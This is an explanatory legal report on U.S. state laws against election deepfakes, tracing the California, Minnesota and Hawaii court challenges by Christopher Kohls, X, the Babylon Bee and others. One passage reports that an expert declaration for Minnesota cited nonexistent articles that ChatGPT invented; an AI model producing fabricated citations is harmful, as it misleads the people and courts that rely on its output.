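Christopher Kohls makes satirical political videos under the name "Mr Reagan" and has about 386,000 YouTube subscribers. On July 26, 2024, days after Joe Biden left the presidential race, he posted a mock campaign ad narrated by an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice. The fake Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and says anyone who criticises her is sexist and racist, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. She also calls herself a "deep state puppet".

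Kohls put the word "parody" in the video's title. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared it the same day without that word, and it gained more than 100 million views, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). Two days later Newsom posted a screenshot of a news story about Musk's post, wrote that such a video "should be illegal", and promised to sign a bill within weeks. He signed both laws on September 17 and announced that he had just made the video illegal in California, and Kohls's lawyers sued minutes later.

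Newsom's posts hurt the state in court. California's lawyers argued that the laws did not restrict parody, but the governor had presented them as his response to a video whose title called it a parody. Musk's post helps the state's case, however, because it shared the clip without that label, and most viewers probably saw the clip unlabeled.

### What the two laws required

Both laws covered "materially deceptive" audio, images and video, meaning digitally made or altered material that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record.

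| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Anyone who distributes the fake in an election message | Platforms with at least a million users in California |
| Duty | Do not distribute it | Answer a user's report within 36 hours; remove or label the fake within 72 |
| Period | 120 days before any California election; up to 60 days after for fakes of elections officials or voting equipment | Removal in the 120 days before an election, labels from six months before; some duties last 60 days after |
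| Who may sue | Candidates, campaign committees, elections officials and anyone who received the fake | Candidates and officials who reported it; state and local prosecutors |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Court orders only |
| Satire | Lawful only with a label | Exempt, but the law does not define it |

AB 2839 prohibited a deepfake of a candidate if it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Elected officials who were not running, such as a sitting governor, had much less protection. The law prohibited a deepfake of such an official only if it was likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome of an election.

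AB 2839 also required malice, in nearly the same sense as in *Sullivan*, so it did not cover people who shared a fake because they believed it was real. This requirement did not protect parodists, who know that the politician never said the words.

California held a primary on June 2, 2026, and a general election on November 3, so the ban would have been in force for about eight months of the year for the statewide contests alone. Local and special elections would have added more time.

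The two laws treated satire differently. If the Harris video counted as parody, X could have left it up, but Kohls could have faced a lawsuit for posting it without the label that AB 2839 required. An earlier version of AB 2839 exempted satire outright. According to Hamilton Lincoln, legislators replaced the exemption with the label in coordination with Newsom's office.

### Section 230 and the removal law

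X and the video site Rumble challenged AB 2655, as did Kohls, the satirical site the Babylon Bee, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who shares their work. Mendez ruled for the two platforms from the bench on August 5, 2025, without deciding their free-speech claims.

Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, so the dispute was over whether AB 2655 treated a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The Ninth Circuit looks at the duty a law imposes and asks whether a company can meet it only by doing a publisher's work. Mendez went through the duties one at a time:

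- Taking down a post is a typical publishing decision, so the removal duty conflicts with Section 230.
- Adding a label changes how the post appears, which is a form of editing.
- The reporting system exists to feed the other two duties, so it fails with them.

He also found that AB 2655's reporting requirement conflicted with Section 230, which protects companies that give users the technical means to restrict objectionable material. The law would have exposed a platform to a lawsuit if the state thought its reporting tool was inadequate.

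The first of California's three main arguments on appeal is that AB 2655 leaves a platform no editorial choice, so a platform that breaks the law is not being punished for an editorial decision. X responds in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that Congress passed Section 230 partly to keep states from making these choices for platforms. X's argument is much stronger, because on California's theory a state could escape Section 230 by making its orders strict enough.

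The state's second argument is stronger. Some Ninth Circuit decisions focus on whether a law forces a company to monitor its users' posts, and AB 2655 required a platform to act only after somebody complained. X replies that removing posts, like monitoring them, is publishing work. It adds that a platform had to find and delete copies of any fake it had already removed, which closely resembles monitoring.

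California also argues that the platforms are only obeying a general duty to follow the law. It relies on *A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024), in which the federal appeals court in New Orleans let sex-trafficking victims sue a company that had sold business software to a website used by traffickers. But Salesforce could have met its duty by refusing the customer, without making any decision about a post, whereas X could comply with AB 2655 only by deleting or labelling its users' posts.

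Legislators had anticipated the conflict with Section 230. The first version of the bill, in February 2024, stated that it did not alter platforms' rights under that law, but the next version, five weeks later, omitted the statement. A state senate committee then predicted a lawsuit over the conflict.

Mendez also accepted that compliance would be "nearly impossible", since a platform can't know everything that every politician has or hasn't said. He counted at least 866 "candidates" in the 2026 elections, but that figure is too high because X's own breakdown includes 57 county clerks and 482 city clerks, whom the law treats as elections officials. Without them there are about 330. His finding still holds, because the law also covered "elected officials" without defining the term, and X carries about 170 billion posts a year.

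A better objection is that AB 2655 exposed platforms to lawsuits for leaving up illegal fakes but set no penalty for taking down lawful jokes. With 72 hours to decide, platforms would have been safest removing anything doubtful.

Section 230 limits the states, but Congress can impose removal duties, as it did in 2025 for intimate images published without consent. A federal version of AB 2655 would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Section 230 also does not protect people who make deepfakes, whom AB 2839 targeted.

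### Subject, opinion and speaker

Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* on August 29, 2025. He found that the law discriminated in three ways.

The ban was content-based, like the sign code in Reed v. Town of Gilbert, because it applied only to material about subjects such as candidates, officials, ballots and voting machines. It was viewpoint-based because it banned only damaging fakes. A deepfake of Kamala Harris insulting veterans could be illegal, while one of her rescuing a veteran would be legal. The ban was also speaker-based because it gave some speakers easier rules than others. Candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves, broadcasters could air fakes with a disclosure, and broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages.

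California replied that the law covered only material that falsely appeared to record real events, and that it resembled the old laws against defamation and fraud. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group that supported the state in the trial court, may have offered the best comparison when it likened AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officials and misusing a person's likeness. *Alvarez* left impersonation laws standing, and cloning a voice is a way of using another person's identity. But the group conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws.

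AB 2839 reached further than defamation or fraud law. Defamation requires damage to a person's reputation, but AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and it also covered harm to "electoral prospects." A fraud victim must have relied on the deception, but AB 2839 had no such requirement. Judge Mendez objected most strongly to the number of possible plaintiffs. Any recipient could sue, whether or not the fake had fooled or injured them, and could claim damages even from someone who had only reposted it. A campaign could have found supporters willing to sue a satirist who opposed its candidate.

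The finding of viewpoint discrimination is easier to dispute, because defamation law also punishes only falsehoods that damage people, and courts do not treat it as viewpoint discrimination. California's ban on fakes that undermine confidence in an election is harder to defend. It would prohibit a fake video of an official falsely claiming that a count was rigged, but allow one of the same official falsely claiming that a botched count had gone smoothly. That difference favours the people who run elections over their critics.

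Mendez's finding of viewpoint discrimination also led him to reject one of the state's better arguments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh a law's lawful applications against its unlawful ones before striking down the whole law on its face. California argued that AB 2839 had many lawful applications, including to fraudulent clips. Mendez relied instead on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks. He read it to mean that a law that favours some ideas over others is invalid in every application, so he had nothing to weigh. He added that AB 2839's unlawful applications would outnumber its lawful ones anyway.

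### Whether fact-checking is enough

Mendez found that California had shown a compelling interest, the first requirement of strict scrutiny. He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections, citing the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire and research presented by the state's expert. Future defenders of such laws can rely on this part of the ruling.

AB 2839 failed because less restrictive means were available. Public figures could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement, and the legislature could have written a narrower law. The state could also have relied on fact-checking, counter-speech that exposes the lie, and teaching voters to recognise fakes.

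California's expert answered that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for a government to correct them. The plaintiffs' expert, John Ayers, pointed to two tools on X: Community Notes, which lets users write and rate corrections to posts, and Grok, an AI chatbot. He described both as solutions that already work at scale. Mendez concluded that California had not offered substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail. The Supreme Court requires governments to show this, not just that a ban would be easier.

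The ruling depended mostly on the burden of proof. The evidence Mendez cites shows that correction tools exist and that many people use them, but it doesn't show that corrections usually arrive before a fake does its damage, or that they reach the same people. New Hampshire voters who answered the fake Biden robocall on the Sunday before the 2024 primary had no Community Note to read. Existing lawsuits are also a weak substitute, because defamation cases take years and the copyright in news footage usually belongs to whoever filmed it, not the politician on screen.

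However, California's own expert conceded that research on the central question, how political deepfakes affect viewers, is limited. He also agreed that better media literacy makes people less likely to believe deepfakes. Another of the plaintiffs' experts, Christopher Lucas, reviewed studies finding that deepfakes had small or statistically insignificant effects on people's beliefs and attitudes, compared with the same falsehoods in plain text. He added that a ban could backfire, since voters who think the state has removed deepfakes from the internet may trust the ones that remain.

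Under strict scrutiny, the government loses when the evidence is this uncertain. A state would have a much better case than California did if it could show that corrections arrive late or that few deceived voters see them.

### The label on the joke

As a fallback, California argued that AB 2839 did not ban satire, because Kohls could have posted his video with a notice that it had been manipulated for satire or parody. The state asked Mendez to judge that requirement under the less strict test the Supreme Court used in *Citizens United* for disclaimers on campaign ads.

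Mendez refused, reasoning that satirists work in a creative setting that campaign-finance rules do not address. He concluded that a mandatory notice "would kill the joke." He also relied on a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, in a different lawsuit by X, that applied strict scrutiny even to a pure transparency rule when it compels non-commercial speech. The notice's size counted against AB 2839 too. The law required letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video, for the video's whole length, and on many of the plaintiffs' videos the notice would have filled the screen. The Ninth Circuit had earlier rejected a health warning that took up a fifth of a soda advertisement.

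The state then suggested that Mendez strike only the size requirement. He answered that the remaining rule would require labels on satire but not on malicious fakes. That was true only because he had already struck down the ban on malicious fakes, and a legislature could avoid the problem by requiring the same modest label on every deceptive fake. He did not rule on such a law, though his choice of strict scrutiny suggests he would be sceptical of it.

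### A law its own lawyers could not apply

AB 2839 was also too vague. A law is unconstitutionally vague when people cannot tell what it forbids, and courts are stricter about this when the law restricts speech. Mendez asked how anyone could know whether a clip would harm a candidate's "electoral prospects". He gave the example of a satirical fake in which a candidate calls for open borders and amnesty for undocumented immigrants, which might please the candidate's base but put off other voters.

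At the hearing, the judge asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, and the lawyer took no position. Earlier in the case, the state had argued that a voter could have thought the video was real. It later argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' parodies because they did not pretend to be authentic. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit has since treated the same video as too obviously a parody to fall under Minnesota's criminal ban.

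The confusion extends beyond lawyers. Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents Rumble, the Babylon Bee and Rickert, says the fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources before labelling a Babylon Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" as satire. Rickert did not share the Harris video, or AI images of police arresting Donald Trump, because she feared that AB 2655 covered them.

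X gives an example of the opposite problem. In August 2024 an account run by the Harris campaign posted a five-second clip of JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, saying that "sometimes the shoe fits" when Democrats call Republicans anti-union. The clip ended just before Vance exempted himself and Trump. Every word in it was real, so it is unclear whether a law about altered recordings would apply. Yet it may have misled people more than the Harris video did.

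Part of the vagueness ruling seems too strong. Juries routinely decide whether a statement damaged someone's reputation and what a reasonable person would have believed. The phrase "electoral prospects" is much harder to defend, and so is letting any recipient argue about its meaning. Mendez also found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for the real thing. He needed that finding to show that AB 2839 covered their work, but it is also the state's best evidence that satire can deceive voters.

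### What is on appeal

Accounts differ on how AB 2655 ended. Hamilton Lincoln reports that California had agreed not to enforce it, "so the district court did not address that law." According to the briefs, which cite the court's orders, Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on August 5, 2025, and on August 20 entered a judgment permanently barring the state from enforcing it against X and Rumble. He approved the agreement afterwards, on August 28. In it, California promised Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert not to enforce the law against any provider of an "interactive computer service", a category that covers social media sites generally. In return, Mendez did not have to decide their constitutional objections to AB 2655. The promise lapses if the Ninth Circuit throws out the Section 230 judgment.

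California's appeal, filed on September 19, 2025 (No. 25-6138), concerns only AB 2655. X and Alliance Defending Freedom raise questions only about that law, and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* also describes the case as limited to it. The state seems not to have appealed the AB 2839 ruling.

AB 2839 has not been repealed. The injunction protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert, and it binds the attorney general, the secretary of state and people who act with them. Another satirist could still cite Mendez's reasoning. The injunction does not stop private viewers from suing, though a judge would probably find that reasoning persuasive and dismiss the case.

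The state filed its opening brief on January 12, 2026, and its opponents answered on March 11. A week later, groups including the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) and the tech trade association NetChoice (2026) filed in support of the platforms and satirists. No oral argument or decision had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

If the Ninth Circuit upholds the judgment on Section 230 alone, similar removal laws will be very hard to defend in the nine western states it covers, but the ruling would not decide whether they violate the First Amendment. Alliance Defending Freedom has asked the court to hold that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. If the court rejects the Section 230 ruling without deciding that question, the case will go back to Mendez, who has already struck down a law with a nearly identical definition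 of deceptive material.

### What a narrower law would need

Mendez suggested several ways to write a law that might survive, including limiting it to demonstrably false statements about voting, such as its date, place or method. The Supreme Court's 2018 remark about polling places supports this limit. Such a law would cover a deepfake of an official announcing the wrong polling day and, less clearly, the fake Biden call.

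He also suggested requiring actual interference, coercion or intimidation, and letting only candidates who were actually harmed sue. These changes would bring the law close to defamation and fraud, but they would make it less able to stop fakes before an election, which was California's goal. A candidate who must prove actual harm will usually win, if at all, after the votes are in. Limiting lawsuits to candidates would also leave out a governor or county clerk who isn't on the ballot, even though a clerk's cloned voice may be the most effective one for spreading lies about how to vote.

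Viewpoint discrimination is harder to fix. A legislature could drop the harm requirement and ban flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, but the law would cover far more speech, and judges would ask what harm a flattering fake does. Requiring proof of a damaged reputation is safer because courts already accept that limit in defamation law.

A state that banned deepfakes only in the last few days before a vote, when no correction can catch up, could answer the counter-speech argument much better than one that bans them for 120 days before every election. The state with the shorter ban would still need evidence, and it should sue the people who make the fakes, not the platforms.

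A law with all of these limits could cover a robocall that gave the wrong voting date. The Harris video would be lawful, with or without a label. The Collins campaign's fake speech by Jon Ossoff would probably be lawful too, unless Ossoff could prove that it had damaged his reputation, in which case he could already sue for defamation.

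## Minnesota's criminal law on election deepfakes

Ten days after Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws, Christopher Kohls and a Minnesota state legislator filed suit in Minnesota, his second over the Harris video. California's laws relied on civil lawsuits, but Minnesota makes spreading an election deepfake a crime, punishable by jail and, for candidates, loss of office. X has also challenged the statute, which is still in force. Judges have ruled only on who may sue and how quickly challengers must act, and have not yet decided whether the statute violates the First Amendment.

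### What prosecutors must prove

The legislature passed the law in May 2023 and amended it a year later. Under the current text, section 609.771 in Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, prosecutors have to prove that:

1. The item is a recording, photograph or other image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows speech or conduct that never happened, and its production depended substantially on technology.
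2. The defendant spread it, or agreed to spread it, knowing that it was a deepfake or recklessly disregarding whether it was.
3. The person depicted did not consent.
4. The defendant meant to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.
5. The defendant spread it within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting had started for a primary or general election.

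The first element excludes human impressionists, so a comedian who imitates Harris's voice without technical help commits no crime under this section, even if many listeners are fooled.

The person depicted does not have to be a candidate, so the law protects more officials than California's ban or the FEC's rule. It can cover a fake of a governor who is not running if the purpose is to affect someone else's race. It would cover the invented advertisement in which Governor Marsh promises to close rural hospitals if the committee ran it to defeat her party's nominee for the legislature, but not if the committee ran it only to defeat her budget.

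The fourth element differs from California's law in a way that helps Minnesota defend its statute. Judge Mendez found AB 2839 viewpoint-based partly because it banned damaging fakes and allowed flattering ones. Minnesota's ban also covers flattering fakes if the person depicted didn't consent and the maker hoped to win votes. But nearly everyone who posts about a candidate shortly before an election hopes to influence the result, so the element excludes very little political speech. The statute also has no exception for satire.

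Broadcasters are not liable for a deepfake in a candidate's ad that federal law requires them to carry. This exemption does not cover deepfakes produced by outside groups.

A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the defendant intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 for a second conviction within five years.

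### The 2024 amendment

The original law applied during the 90 days before any election. Legislators replaced that period with the two current ones. Absentee voting in Minnesota normally starts 46 days before an election, so the autumn period is now about half as long. The period before party conventions is new, and it extends the law to much of the spring.

The legislature also made the crime harder to prove. The 2023 version covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that an item was a deepfake, so a careless person could have been guilty. The amendment replaced that standard with reckless disregard, according to the marked-up text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The new standard is close to the actual malice standard from *Sullivan* and makes the law easier to defend.

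The new penalty for candidates makes the law harder to defend. A judge must declare that a convicted candidate for state or local office has forfeited the nomination or the office. Anyone convicted is also barred from appointment to certain public offices. The forfeiture does not apply to candidates for Congress, probably because the Constitution does not let states add to the qualifications for federal office.

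Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the plaintiffs' lawyers' page on the case, calls the forfeiture penalty "completely unique" and argues that it could only subvert the voters' will. "Completely unique" is an overstatement, because the section borrows the forfeiture procedure from an older Minnesota statute on campaign offences. The objection about the voters' will is serious. Section 609.771 doesn't require proof that the fake changed any votes, so a legislator who won easily could lose the seat over one reposted clip. The defence that nobody should keep an office they tried to win with a forgery is much stronger for a candidate who commissions a fake than for one who shares it.

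### One video, with and without its label

Kohls's co-plaintiff was Mary Franson, a Republican member of the Minnesota House. In July 2024 she reshared Elon Musk's post of the Harris video, which did not carry Kohls's "parody" label, without adding one herself. She and Kohls sued Attorney General Keith Ellison and a county attorney in September 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction on October 11.

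In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the federal trial court in Minnesota refused to temporarily block the law. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld her ruling on February 9, 2026, in an opinion by Chief Judge Steven Colloton.

People who challenge a criminal law before being charged must show that they plan to do something the law arguably forbids and that they face a credible threat of prosecution. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Colloton (2026) explained that Kohls could not show this because his labels told viewers not to take the videos as fact. A labelled parody is not "so realistic" that a reasonable person would believe it, so it is not a deepfake under the statute.

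Kohls's two other arguments failed for lack of evidence. He said that he also posted videos without labels, but he had not shown the trial court any. He also said that the law would deter others from sharing his work and reduce his income, but he offered no evidence that anyone had held back, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

Franson did have standing, because without the label a reasonable person might take the voice for Harris's. The state argued that nobody would believe the video even without a disclaimer, but its own expert had testified that users often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real. There was also evidence that Governor Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had thought the video realistic. Both had publicly condemned it, and their complaints helped establish Franson's standing.

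Minnesota's lawyers had the same problem as California's. They had to justify the law by arguing that deepfakes fool voters, but keep the plaintiffs out of court by arguing that this deepfake would fool nobody.

Oddly, under the ruling, a person who makes a fake and labels it is safe, while someone who reposts it without the label may be committing a crime. A reposter who believes the clip is real has a defence, because the law requires knowledge or recklessness, but one who knows it is a joke and assumes everyone else does too may not have one.

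### A parody exception that the text lacks

In March 2026 Kohls and Franson asked all the active judges of the Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. In *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, their lawyers, Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026), pointed out that the word "PARODY" appeared in the video's YouTube title but not in the video itself. The statute's test is how realistic a recording is, and a title beside a recording doesn't make the voice in it less realistic. The lawyers argued that the three-judge panel had invented a "labeled-as-parody exception" and that Minnesota could amend the law to remove it.

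They also argued that the judges had applied the wrong test. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it is enough that a law arguably covers what a plaintiff wants to say, and plaintiffs do not have to admit that they would break it. The three judges quoted that test but then held outright that Kohls's videos were not deepfakes.

This second argument is stronger. On the first, the judges' reading is defensible, because a clip's title affects what a reasonable person believes about it, and courts usually read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. But the opposite reading seems at least arguable, which would have been enough under *Driehaus*. The judges also left open how visible a label must be. Kohls's video had a one-word notice in its title and a separate disclaimer about edited sounds and images. The faint label on the Talarico ad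 would be a much harder case.

The Eighth Circuit denied the petition, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports. Kohls therefore has a federal ruling that his labelled videos are legal in Minnesota, but state courts have the final say on what a state statute means and don't have to follow a federal court's reading.

### Why waiting cost Franson the injunction

Franson still lost because she waited more than sixteen months after the law passed to ask for an injunction. Such an injunction requires a threat of irreparable harm, and Colloton reasoned that someone facing that harm would have asked sooner. Franson had known about the law from the start because she voted for it as a legislator. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute notes that the measure came up between two others on deepfake pornography.

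She gave three explanations for the delay. She said it began in July 2024, when the amended law took effect, but the judges replied that the basic ban had not changed. She said there were no federal elections in 2023 that she wanted to post about, but there were state and local ones, and she had described a general practice of sharing satirical videos of politicians. She also relied on Supreme Court decisions holding that even a brief loss of free-speech rights is an irreparable injury. The judges answered that those cases did not involve delay, and that the Supreme Court has required reasonable diligence even from plaintiffs who raise First Amendment claims.

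Her first explanation deserved a fuller answer than Colloton gave. Colloton wrote that the amendments altered only the law's timing and penalties, but they also changed the standard of knowledge. That change narrowed the crime and did not help her, but the new penalty did matter to her. Before July 2024, a conviction for a first offence would have meant at most a short jail term and a fine. Afterwards, it could also have ended her career in the legislature. She waited about three months after the penalty changed.

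Schulman and colleagues objected more broadly that delay should count only when it is too late to prevent the harm. They wrote that a law against criticising the government would do as much damage in its tenth year as in its first. That is true of the law, but a judge deciding on emergency relief also has to consider the plaintiff, and someone who has lived with a ban for over a year has a weak argument that the case cannot wait for a trial.

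Plaintiffs in this position must sue soon after a law passes, but they also need evidence that it threatens them, and the clearest evidence often appears only near an election. Franson's repost of the Harris video, the basis of her standing, came fourteen months after the law passed. But the trial judge found that she had shared arguably illegal material as early as 2021, so she could probably have sued sooner.

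The plaintiffs lost more time by agreeing to pause the case in the trial court during their appeal. Their lawyer told the appeals judges that they wanted guidance on the constitutional question, but Colloton wrote that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it need not decide. He also noted that the case could probably have moved toward a final ruling in the year since Provinzino refused the injunction. Franson can still ask for a permanent injunction, for which her delay matters much less, and Kohls may offer new evidence that the law threatens him. Meanwhile, the state can keep enforcing the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

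Delay also hurt xAI, Musk's AI company, when it challenged a state ban on software that makes fake nude images. At the end of July 2026, a federal judge in Minnesota cited the trial court's ruling against Franson in refusing xAI an emergency order. xAI had filed nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect.

### X could not show that it would break the law

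X sued Ellison in April 2025, arguing that the statute violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments and conflicted with Section 230, the federal law it later used to defeat California's removal rules. In a statement quoted by Fortune, X said the law would "criminalize innocuous, election-related speech, including humor". In July Provinzino put the constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal was over but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

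X asked her to rule on that claim without a trial. On December 2, 2025, she held that X had no standing to raise it. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes much of her reasoning on the elements of the crime in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*. X had not shown that it knew of particular deepfakes or was reckless about them, or that it wanted to injure a candidate or sway an election. She described the company as "agnostic about a user's motivation". She also found that its terms of service were not an agreement to spread deepfakes. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, X's lawyer had conceded the point about intent at the hearing.

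Reports disagree about the formal result. MediaPost wrote that the judge "threw out" X's claim that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's law, and FindLaw also describes a dismissal. Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, reported only that she had denied X's request for a ruling in its favour. The difference has little practical effect. A federal judge who finds no standing cannot decide the claim, so the Section 230 question remains open, and a dismissal for lack of standing would normally leave X free to try again with better evidence.

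X's challenge in California was much easier because AB 2655 told large platforms to remove posts. Minnesota's statute does not mention platforms and punishes only people who act with a particular state of mind. X can accept its defeat in Minnesota because the judge explained why a neutral host probably isn't committing the crime. But the ruling rewards the wrong behaviour. X lost partly because it leaves the checking of fakes to its users, and a company that carefully reviewed complaints about deepfakes would be more likely to know what it was hosting. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to stop the law from punishing websites for moderating.

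By August 2026 Provinzino's court was holding the Kohls case for possible coordination with X's suit, and no ruling on the First Amendment question had been publicly reported by early December. When a judge does rule on it, Minnesota will have some advantages over California, because its law does not let every offended viewer sue for damages or require satirists to fill the screen with a notice.

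But a criminal conviction is a harsher sanction than anything in AB 2839, and the state will have to prove that milder measures would not work. On that point, Ellison's office submitted a statement from Jeff Hancock, a professor who concluded that counter-speech was not enough to deal with deepfakes. The statement cited nonexistent articles that ChatGPT had made up when Hancock used it. The office asked to file a corrected version, but Provinzino excluded the statement. Minnesota also has a separate law against misleading people about how, when or where to vote in order to stop them from voting. Mendez suggested a limit of that kind for California, and challengers can point to the Minnesota law as the narrower alternative.

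### Enforcement before an election

It is unclear how often prosecutors have used section 609.771. The Eighth Circuit's opinion discusses only the threat of prosecution and does not mention anyone the state has charged.

A possible test case came up in April 2026, when a campaign text message attacked Adam Schwarze, a Republican running for the US Senate. It included an apparently AI-generated image of him with Nikki Haley, the former ambassador to the United Nations. A city council member and a former state senator complained, according to FOX 9's *AI campaign text sparks deepfake law questions in Minnesota* (2026). The Republican convention was in May, so the message fell within the 90-day window.

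Prosecutors could have established several elements without much trouble. The law covers still images, and a text attacking a candidate is good evidence of intent to injure him. Prosecutors would also have had to identify who made or sent the image and show that the sender knew it was fake or didn't care whether it was. The hardest question might have been whether a picture of two politicians side by side shows "conduct" if its message is simply that they are allies.

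The Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State warned in its guidance for the 2024 elections, *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), that an investigation may take longer than the time left before an election. It advised officials to publish correct information when a deepfake is wrong about how to vote.

The statute also offers a faster remedy, an injunction against anyone who is spreading a deepfake or seems about to. The attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted or a candidate likely to be harmed can ask a court for one. Schwarze and Haley could both have applied, since Haley was depicted and did not need to be a candidate. But judges are reluctant to grant injunctions, and whoever asked for one would have had to defend the statute against the First Amendment arguments that courts have so far avoided.

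## Labelling laws in Hawaii, Montana and other states

More than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated political advertising by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Minnesota bans election deepfakes outright, but the most common kind of law requires a label telling viewers that the material came from AI.

Federal judges ruled against Hawaii's labelling law in January 2026 and Montana's in September, although both states let people publish any deepfake that carried the required notice. Labelling laws appeal to legislators because a labelled ad can still run and because the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on campaign ads in *Citizens United*.

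### Labels, bans and the calendar

New Mexico and Mississippi require labels. Colorado and Washington also require a marker in the file's metadata, the hidden information attached to it. Maryland and Texas ban realistic AI impersonations meant to deceive voters. Virginia lets people sue over AI depictions they did not agree to.

Hawaii and Montana wrote their labelling rules as bans with an exception for labelled content, so a speaker who leaves off the label faces the penalties of a ban. In most states the candidate depicted can sue whoever paid for the ad, but in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

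Most of the laws described so far apply only for a set period before a vote, which is 30 days in Texas. The National Republican Senatorial Committee released its Talarico ad in March 2026, outside that period, so it did not have to argue that the ad was satire or that its faint label was good enough. A longer period would have covered the ad but been harder to defend, because Talarico had months to respond. Any campaign can use the same gap by publishing early and letting supporters share the clip.

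Many of the laws also protect only candidates. Montana's definition of "candidate" includes current officeholders, but its ban covers deepfakes of a candidate or party "on the ballot", so the invented Governor Marsh would probably have no protection there in a year when she was not running. Hawaii's law was broader. It applied only to advertisements about a candidate or ballot question, but the person depicted could be anyone, so it would have covered a clone of Marsh's voice in an ad about a ballot measure.

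### What Hawaii prohibited

Governor Josh Green signed Hawaii's Act 191 in 2024. It applied from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election, about nine months in 2026. During that period, it prohibited distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or chances, or of changing how people voted. Prosecutors did not have to show that harm resulted.

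The media had to be an advertisement, made with AI or other digital technology, that would convince a reasonable viewer that someone had said or done something they had not. Apart from small items such as bumper stickers, an "advertisement" meant any communication, paid or unpaid, that identified a candidate or ballot question, even by implication, and supported or opposed that candidate or question. At a hearing in December 2025, the state's lawyer conceded that the Act covered private messages seen by only one person.

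The attorney general and local prosecutors could bring criminal charges. The Campaign Spending Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance rules, could impose fines or refer cases to prosecutors. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, but an offence committed with intent to cause violence was a felony. The person depicted and any organisation representing voters likely to be deceived could sue for damages.

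Anyone could avoid this by adding a label. The Babylon Bee, the satirical site that also sued California, refused to add one, as did Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Green with signs declaring free speech cancelled and demanding labels on satire. She also planned one of Donald Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat, for re-election.

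Hawaii's lawyers argued that the Act did not cover the plaintiffs' work because no reasonable person would believe satire, but the state never promised not to enforce it against them. In *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii noted that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news. She held that the Act arguably covered both plaintiffs, which was enough to let them sue. Christopher Kohls failed at the same stage in Minnesota because he labelled his videos.

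The Trump image is the hardest of O'Brien's examples to defend as harmless. A viewer who missed the joke would be wrong about whether Trump had endorsed Green, much as voters in Queens would have been wrong about the endorsements that Jonathan Rinaldi allegedly invented. Rinaldi allegedly wanted people to believe his posts, but Act 191 did not require intent to deceive, so it treated the two cases alike.

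### Why Judge Park struck it down

Park ruled on January 30, 2026, three days before the Act was due to apply again. The state had conceded that the law regulated speech based on its subject, and Park found that it also favoured some speakers, since it exempted most broadcasters and online services. She therefore applied strict scrutiny.

She accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, as Judge Mendez had in California. But she found three ways to pursue it that restricted less speech:

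- The state could answer fakes with facts, or track and flag them in a public database.
- It could teach voters to recognise them. The state's own expert agreed that this helps, and his only reservation was that it would cost more than a ban.
- It could enforce existing laws. Hawaii already punishes knowingly false information about how to vote or whether a candidate has withdrawn, and the state conceded that much of what the Act covered was also defamation.

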